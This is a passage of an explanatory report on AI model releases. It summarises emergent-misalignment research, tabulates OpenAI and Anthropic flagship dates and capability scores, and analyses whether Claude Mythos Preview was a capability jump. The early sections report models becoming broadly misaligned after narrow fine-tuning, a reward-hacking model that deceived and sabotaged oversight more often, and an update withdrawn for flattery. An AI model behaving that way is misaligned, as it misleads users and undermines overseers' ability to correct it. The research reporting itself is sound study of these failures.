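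In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the correct answers did no harm, but wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the team rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, although a reward gives a model much less information than a complete example does.

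Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad data while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once three quarters of the examples were bad. Below those levels the model passed the test, but its internal activity had already begun to change. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into distinct features, the team found a feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

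Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that the easiest way for it to get better at giving bad advice is to adopt a character who would give it and who also behaves badly elsewhere. Nadaf tested a similar idea on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, he found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated fields. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Blocking the shared pattern also erased the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Nadaf could not reproduce the result of the security-course control. Flawed code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order.

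Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that within one training run, misalignment usually rose smoothly, along a logarithmic curve, as the model's loss on the narrow data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to find a run that learnt the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but none did meaningfully better. So a little more of the same training tends to cause a little more misalignment, but that misalignment spreads well beyond the subject of the training.

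The amount of bad training data is a poor predictor of its effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selected 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%. Testers can also miss the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes into the training data of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. At one mixture, GPT-4o behaved almost normally on general questions but gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned the sea. As the share of poisonous recipes grew, the misalignment spread to questions unrelated to the sea.

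Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored the results on 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded items in the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they recorded (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* and *r′* are the rates of the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. This is the share of the possible increase that took place, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its score may reflect incompetence.

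Domingues and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on the eight questions that Betley's team had selected. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer that compares one overall safety score before and after an update could easily miss such a change. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

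Small corrections can have broad effects too. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it further on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and using 120 examples of good health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5%. A developer that notices this kind of problem after a release may be able to repair the model quickly.

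### When one release trains the next

A released model can affect later models even if its developer learns nothing from the release, because people post its answers online and developers train new ones on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3. People tend to post only the answers that worked, and Corrêa's team proved that training on such a selection is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

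The proof compares ordinary fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* to prompt *x*, and ∇log π(*y*|*x*) the direction in which its parameters must move to make that output more likely. REINFORCE collects *N* outputs and moves the parameters by the average of *R* · ∇log π(*y*|*x*), where *R* is each output's reward. Now set *R* to 1 for outputs that people keep and 0 for those they discard. The discarded ones drop out of the sum, and if people keep *N₊* outputs, the update becomes

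(*N₊*/*N*) × the average of ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over the kept outputs.

Fine-tuning on the kept outputs alone uses the same average, so the two methods push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in the size of the push. Each output from an earlier model has an additional weight, equal to the earlier model's probability of writing it divided by the current model's. This pulls the current model most strongly towards outputs that the earlier model wrote readily but the current model would rarely write.

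Corrêa and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on its own solutions to planning puzzles, using 1,000 puzzles from each of three families. A program checked the model's plans and discarded the failures. For each solved puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest plan from any generation so far, and they trained the next generation on these plans. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen from 52 to 154 in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, from 41 to 206 in a family about Mars rovers, and from 33 to 97 in the box-pushing game Sokoban. When they kept the failures in the Blocksworld data, the fifth generation solved only 79.

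The gains were uneven, even though each generation used the same procedure. The first generation accounted for more than half of the total improvement in Blocksworld and in the rovers family. The researchers also tested each generation on the puzzles whose solutions went into the training data, so part of the improvement may come from memorizing solutions that earlier attempts found by luck. But later generations found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld, while the original model mostly stopped at 20.

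In the experiment, a program applied an explicit selection rule. On the open web, people choose which model answers to post, and later models train partly on those posts, so people's choices act as a reward that nobody designed. Some people post an answer because it solved their problem, others because it was funny or told them what they wanted to hear. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward may conflict with a developer's safety training and that biases in the selection may accumulate over generations. Wang's experiments with o3-mini suggest that such a reward could have broad effects, since rewarding wrong answers in one field changed behaviour in others. Nobody has shown this whole process happening between two commercial models, and developers don't publish how much of their training text came from earlier models. Releasing more often would speed up the process only if developers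 also refreshed their training data more often.

### From the laboratory to commercial releases

The emergent-misalignment experiments mostly used deliberately bad data, which companies try to remove. Wang and colleagues saw weaker effects with material closer to everyday training. Models they trained on ordinary human-written answers became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model whose training let it cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the team's main misalignment test, even though it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. A company could more plausibly make this mistake by accident than train on deliberately bad data.

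Researchers running experiments know exactly what they changed, but the public rarely knows what changed between two point releases. A company may change the training data, training method, built-in instructions and available tools all at once, and a small change in version number may involve far more training than any of the experiments did. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. This shows that a routine update can change behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, but one case is not enough to estimate how common such changes are.

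The experiments also can't establish how often small updates have large effects. Betley, Wang and Domingues were studying misalignment, so they wrote papers about their misaligned models, while a company tests candidate versions and tries to discard the bad ones. Commercial releases should therefore misbehave less often than the laboratory rates suggest, at least in the ways the company tests for. To measure the frequency, a company would have to run broad tests on every update, including those it rejected, and publish the results with a description of what it changed.

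## Release dates and capability scores from GPT-3 to GPT-6

GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3, GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5. OpenAI released six other flagships between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another six between GPT-5 and Astra in less than half the time. Anthropic, which had no public product before 2023, now releases models more often than OpenAI.

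The next two tables list the models that each company offered as its best or as the top model in one of its main lines. They leave out cheaper versions and the more expensive "Pro" versions. Most of the dates and scores come from Epoch AI, but GPT-4 Turbo is listed under the date OpenAI announced it, about eleven weeks before Epoch's date.

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since the last | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
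| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 30 Nov 2022 | 916 | 113.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 104 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 237 | 126.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | 135.8 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 72 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
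| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | 167 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | – |

| Anthropic model | Release | Days since the last | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 Mar 2023 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 11 Jul 2023 | 119 | 119.5 |
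| Claude 2.1 | 21 Nov 2023 | 133 | 118.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 100 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 112 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 124 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 125 | 141.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 144.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | 146.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | 150.0 |
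| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | – | – |

The GPT-3.5 score belongs to a version from June 2023, and Epoch published Astra's score later than the others.

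A chart that drew nearly a million views on X in September 2026 showed the interval between OpenAI and Anthropic flagships falling from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the chart and adds its own count. The tables contain five releases in 2023, or one every 73 days, which matches the chart. They contain six in 2024 and ten in 2025, or one every 61 and 37 days, and twelve in 2026 by 22 September, or one every 22 days. Counting three more releases in 2026 would give the chart's 18 days. Candidates include GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI launched together as cheaper relatives of Astra, and Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

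The 18-day interval is for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Between January and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released a flagship about every 54 days and Anthropic about every 40. Each company's interval was roughly three times as long in 2023, so releases have sped up whether the companies are counted together or separately.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart with a forecast of one model a day by early 2027. The chart gives little support for that. The interval between releases halved twice in three years. At that pace, it would take another six years to halve about four more times and reach one day.

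### Google and the open-weight developers

Google releases its top models less often than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its steps are larger. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 135.6 in February 2025, and 54 days later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 7.2 points above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro added only 1.6 points in February 2026, and the cheaper Flash models that followed stayed around 154 until at least July. The French technology site Clubic lists two more top models from the autumn, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

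Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also improve in large steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 133.1 with V3 and 139.7 with R1, a reasoning model it released 25 days later. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, gained 6.3 points between Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, nearly twice what the frontier trend would predict for 87 days. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score of 157.3 more than four months earlier. A large step by a company behind the frontier can therefore be unsurprising to people who follow the leading models.

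Adding the Chinese developers makes the pace look much faster. 新智元 counts at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese companies between January and 22 September 2026, plus 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic, or about one every six days in total. NDTV cites a tally by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September alone, and compares it with at least ten to twelve from the large American companies, including variants and sub-tiers. These totals depend on what counts as a model, and few of the models counted raised the best score anywhere.

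### Seventeen new records

The next table lists every date from GPT-4's release to June 2026 on which a model beat the highest ECI score so far. If a company released two record-breaking models on the same day, only the higher-scoring one appears.

| Date | Model | ECI (90% interval) | Step | Days as record holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | – | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 0.3 | 40 |
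| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (new version) | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 1.1 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 1.2 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 6.6 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 6.0 | 104 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2.4 | 55 |
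| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 0.5 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 0.3 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 2.0 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 1.2 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.3 | 49 |
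| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 3.2 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0.8 | – |

The seventeen steps add up to 36.3 points, and the median step is 2.0. The steps on two dates in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, account for 12.7 points, more than a third of the total. Counting same-day models separately would give more steps, but smaller ones, with a median of about 1.2.

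Most of these steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty intervals because Epoch defines the scale by setting them at 130 and 150. Of the other fifteen record-setters, only o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro have intervals entirely above the old record, which is a rough test of whether a model improved on it. The remaining ten may have been no better than the models they replaced.

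The scores also shift as Epoch AI adds results. Its earlier table has Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, 1.5 points lower than the later one, a difference of about five weeks of progress at the trend's pace. Fable 5 was especially hard to measure because Anthropic's safeguards blocked it from answering some test questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Evaluators could score a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which they did for roughly 8% of the tasks in one composite index.

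GPT-4 held the lead for its first year, longer than any other model has. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The table gives the same count and a median of 48 days. The Decoder offers two possible explanations, that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become much fiercer since. The second needs qualifying, because OpenAI overtook its own model in eight of the 17 changes. Four successive OpenAI models led continuously from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026.

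The record rose 16.5 points in 2024, 12.4 in 2025, and 7.4 between January and 9 June 2026, an annual rate of 16.9. Over the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic went from releasing six flagships a year to a rate of about sixteen. The number of record dates grew much less, from six in 2024 to seven in 2025 and four by 9 June 2026. Of the nineteen flagships in the first two tables released between January 2025 and July 2026, twelve set no record, so the extra releases have mostly been below the frontier.

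A customer can see a large jump in capability even when the record score barely rises. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but it scored 4.8 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. At the trend's pace, scores would rise by less than half a point in twelve days.

### Whether the reasoning models were a jump

Epoch's older trend line rose 6 points a year. If it had continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on 17 December 2024 would have been 133.0, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that day. The 9.7-point gap equals 19 months of progress at the old rate, and even the low end of o1's uncertainty interval was 16 months ahead of the old trend. Reasoning models were therefore a jump in capability compared with earlier models.

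In hindsight, o1's lead looks much smaller. A single straight line fitted to the sixteen records from April 2024 to June 2026 rises 15.8 points a year, and o1 lies 3.1 points above it, a lead of 2.4 months. Epoch AI likewise describes the change as an acceleration, and dates a 90% increase in the rate of progress to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. The 19-month figure comes from a line fitted without the later models. Observers in December 2024 didn't have those models' scores, so that figure better measures how surprised they should have been.

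Frequent updates gave little warning of this jump. The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August and November 2024 scored 129.1 and 129.4, compared with 128.8 for the original. These updates added only 0.6 points in six months, while OpenAI was preparing a 13-point advance in a separate line of models. Non-reasoning models continued to improve at their old pace afterwards. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 5 points less than o1.

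OpenAI softened the change by releasing o1-preview and o1-mini three months before o1. This split the gain into two steps of 6.6 and 6.0 points, each about three times the usual size. People outside the company had three months to study a reasoning model before the stronger one arrived, which helped, though much less than preventing the jump would have.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that AI normally develops through long periods of stasis broken by sudden leaps, an idea they take from evolutionary biology. They cite the ECI's 2024 acceleration as evidence. This evidence is weak, because growth can speed up without a sudden leap, and the record score kept rising throughout the next two years. GPT-4's long lead is better evidence of stasis, since the best score rose only 0.3 points in nearly a year.

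Baciak and colleagues also define a leap differently. Their formula tracks how use is spread among AI systems and registers a leap when that spread changes faster than some threshold. Their clearest recent example is DeepSeek's R1, which they say erased $589 billion in market value in January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, 3 points below o1, so the market fell without any jump in the best available capability. OpenAI already offered similar reasoning ability, and investors were shocked by who had built R1 and at what price.

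### From one generation to the next

The ECI can't be used to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4, because Epoch AI's scores start in 2023. Most tests that GPT-3 could attempt had also become too easy by the time of GPT-5. For longer comparisons, Epoch uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures it on tasks that human experts have also been timed doing. At a 50% success rate, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. According to Epoch, both increases fit the longer trend.

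GPT-5's smaller multiple doesn't mean progress had slowed, because the interval before its release was also shorter. The earlier factor of 36 is 5.2 doublings in 1,020 days, or one every 197 days. GPT-5's factor of 25 is 4.6 doublings in 877 days, or one every 189 days.

METR later revised its tasks. Its January 2026 table, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 61. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would leave a factor of at least 49. On those figures, GPT-5 was a larger advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 was over GPT-3, although the GPT-3 comparison uses the older tasks, so the two factors aren't on the same scale.

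The ECI covers the last two generations. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4, and Astra scored about 17 above GPT-5. Astra's gain was smaller but took less than half as long, so the yearly rate rose from 9.9 points to 15.8.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed

GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4 by every measure above, but much of the press treated it as a failure. The AI newsletter Obsolete collects the reactions in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. New Scientist saw modest gains that suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete attributes these reactions to critics comparing GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

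The scores support that explanation. OpenAI's o3-pro, released 58 days before GPT-5, scored 147.5, so about 90% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was already available. GPT-5 added 2.5 points, compared with the 2.2 expected from the trend over that interval. By contrast, ChatGPT users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in March 2023 saw the score rise about 13 points at once.

The size of the jump also depended on which model a person had been using. GPT-5 scored 20.6 points above the last version of GPT-4o that Epoch tested, so for someone who had never tried o3, it was potentially a bigger change than GPT-4 had been. Many of these users would not have seen the full difference, because GPT-5 in ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model and saved deeper reasoning for harder ones. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, a launch-day analysis, predicted that insiders would be disappointed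 and nearly everyone else would be happy. Some ordinary users were also unhappy, mainly because OpenAI had removed the older models they liked.

The choice of benchmarks made GPT-5's improvement look smaller. A New Scientist journalist pointed Obsolete to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. GPT-4's score left at most 14 points to gain, so GPT-5 could not have matched the previous jump. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, left more room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of them and GPT-5 solved 65%.

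Interconnects took the launch as evidence that releases had become so frequent that each step was smaller, even though the steps added up to a big change. The first part of the claim for iterative deployment is that frequent releases make each step smaller, and that held here. Interconnects also thought GPT-5 strained the arguments for an exponential takeoff, and expected benchmark scores to improve a little more slowly from then on. That slowdown didn't happen in the ten months after GPT-5, when the ECI record rose 12.5 points, an annual rate of 14.9.

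Obsolete argues that this kind of misreading is dangerous. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China again. Obsolete attributes that decision to the disappointing launch, but it shows only that one followed the other, and there were other reasons to permit the sales. Its broader worry is more persuasive. If the public and the press compare each release only with the last one, small steps can leave officials less concerned than the total progress would justify. Altman wanted to avoid shocking the world, but the shock of GPT-4 had also prompted open letters, warnings from leading researchers and political attention.

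Naming also contributed. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, with double-digit gains on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests. Obsolete suggests that o3 would have seemed worthier of the name GPT-5. If OpenAI had given it that name, the public would have seen the same models in the same order but might have concluded that AI was speeding up.

### One model on several tests

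The size of GPT-6 Astra's gain depends on the test and on the earlier model it is compared with. Epoch scored Astra at 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5, the last model in the table of records. The trend would have predicted a gain of 3.3 points over the 86 days between them. Astra scored about 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, which came out 56 days earlier, when the trend would have predicted a gain of 2. Both differences are approximate because Epoch re-estimates older scores as it adds data. On a different scale, the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, Astra also gained 6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tied with Claude Fable 5.1. An OpenAI customer and someone who used every company's models could therefore disagree about whether Astra was a leap.

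Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a leap. The ARC Prize Foundation's test puts a model into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, more than doubling the best result in six weeks.

Part of that leap comes from the percentage scale, on which scores move slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*, are a better guide to steady improvement. They rose from 0.0037 to 0.43 between March and July, a factor of 116 in about four months, or 3.3 per month. From July to September they rose from 0.43 to 1.68, a factor of 3.9 in 41 days, or 2.7 per month. By this measure, Astra continued a very fast climb but didn't speed it up. This is only a rough check,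 because it uses three data points and the score also depends on how efficiently a model acts. The ECI uses a similar principle, item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a model gets right. It also averages over dozens of benchmarks, so a sudden gain on one test moves it only a little.

On the same day, the foundation also ran Astra with a different harness, the software that passes a model its observations and manages what it remembers. With this second harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. The 37-point gain was larger than the 32.5-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. OpenAI gave the higher figure in its announcement and said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Comparing Opus 5's 30% with Astra's 99.9% involves a difference in harness as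 well as in model, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

Results differed on other tests that month. On its own simulations of office work on a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. 新智元 reports that three weeks later, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 97% on a web-programming benchmark, while Opus 5.5 led a writing benchmark by 307 points. The blogger who reported this gain, the largest single gain in the writing benchmark's history, at first suspected a bug.

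Some releases mainly lower the price. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new model for the hardest projects. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that it scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The ECI doesn't count cost, but a threefold fall in price could make it worthwhile for a business to automate a job that was previously too expensive, even if the model's ability had hardly changed.

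### Models missing from the record

All these steps are between models that outsiders could test. The tables above leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened only to selected organisations in 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, which independent evaluators couldn't test at all because Anthropic didn't release it publicly.

A later review suggests that omitting unreleased models matters. In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which included a trend on the company's own version of the ECI. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR's trend was higher than the one Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders cannot check how far apart the two trends were at any date, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.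 The median step of about 2 points therefore describes public releases, and the steps between successive models inside the companies may have been larger or smaller.

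## Claude Mythos Preview as a test for a jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6, and decided not to sell it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out.

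Mythos Preview offers a rare view of progress inside a company, because Anthropic published measurements of a model it was holding back, and several outsiders then tested it. Estimates of its lead over the trend range from less than one month to seven months. They differ mostly because analysts compared it with different models, tested different versions and counted different skills.

### Two lines through Anthropic's scores

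Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the AECI. It kept Epoch AI's method and most of Epoch's data on about 300 models, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are therefore not comparable with public ECI scores.

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only the Claude models whose best score beat that of every earlier model. It then chose one of these models as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. Anthropic did this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

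The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. It rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, if the break is placed at Opus 4.6. Both calculations use the same scores, so the choice of breakpoint alone more than doubles the apparent acceleration.

Some algebra explains why. Let *b* be the old slope, *J* the number of points by which the new model exceeds the old trend, and *t* the time in years between the breakpoint and the new model. A line from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new model's score has the slope *b* + *J*/*t*, so the ratio is

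1 + *J*/(*b* · *t*).

A fixed lead *J* looks like a violent acceleration if *t* is short and a mild one if *t* is long. Anthropic later put *J* at 5.8 points and *b* at 13.6 points a year, which gives these values:

| Breakpoint | Days to Mythos Preview | Ratio from the formula | Ratio Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.6 | 4.28 |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| One year earlier | 365 | 1.4 | – |

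Anthropic's ratios differ from the formula's partly because Anthropic fitted its lines to all the scores on each side and used an earlier edition of the index, but both sets of ratios follow the same pattern. If Anthropic had announced the same model 30 days later, the lead would have shrunk to 4.7 points, and the formula's ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4.

When the break is placed at Opus 4.6, only one model comes after it. One score is not enough to tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off gain that the old trend will eventually catch up with. Anthropic acknowledged this and wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

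The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, and a near-perfect result gives little information about how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars for Mythos Preview. It was most concerned about the selection of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could raise or lower the score. It also repeated the calculation at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every Claude model had looked like a break when it was new.

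*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, identifies a mistake in the first chart. Anthropic had assigned the score of 130, which anchors the scale, to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original version. This stretched the scale and inflated differences in points, but it did not change the slope ratios because it stretched both slopes equally. Anthropic corrected the error in its next system card.

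### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic published the correction in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model it released to the public on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. This time Anthropic used a simpler test, fitting one line to the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and measuring how far the new models lay from it. The line rises 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or 5.1 months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

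This is a better test for a jump than the slope ratio because it doesn't need a breakpoint. It also measures the gap between what Anthropic had and what it sold. Mythos Preview scored about 4.5 points higher than a model that came out nine days later, a difference equal to four months of progress at the usual pace. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported that the company's launch chart placed Opus 4.7 above its public rivals and below Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as "less broadly capable".

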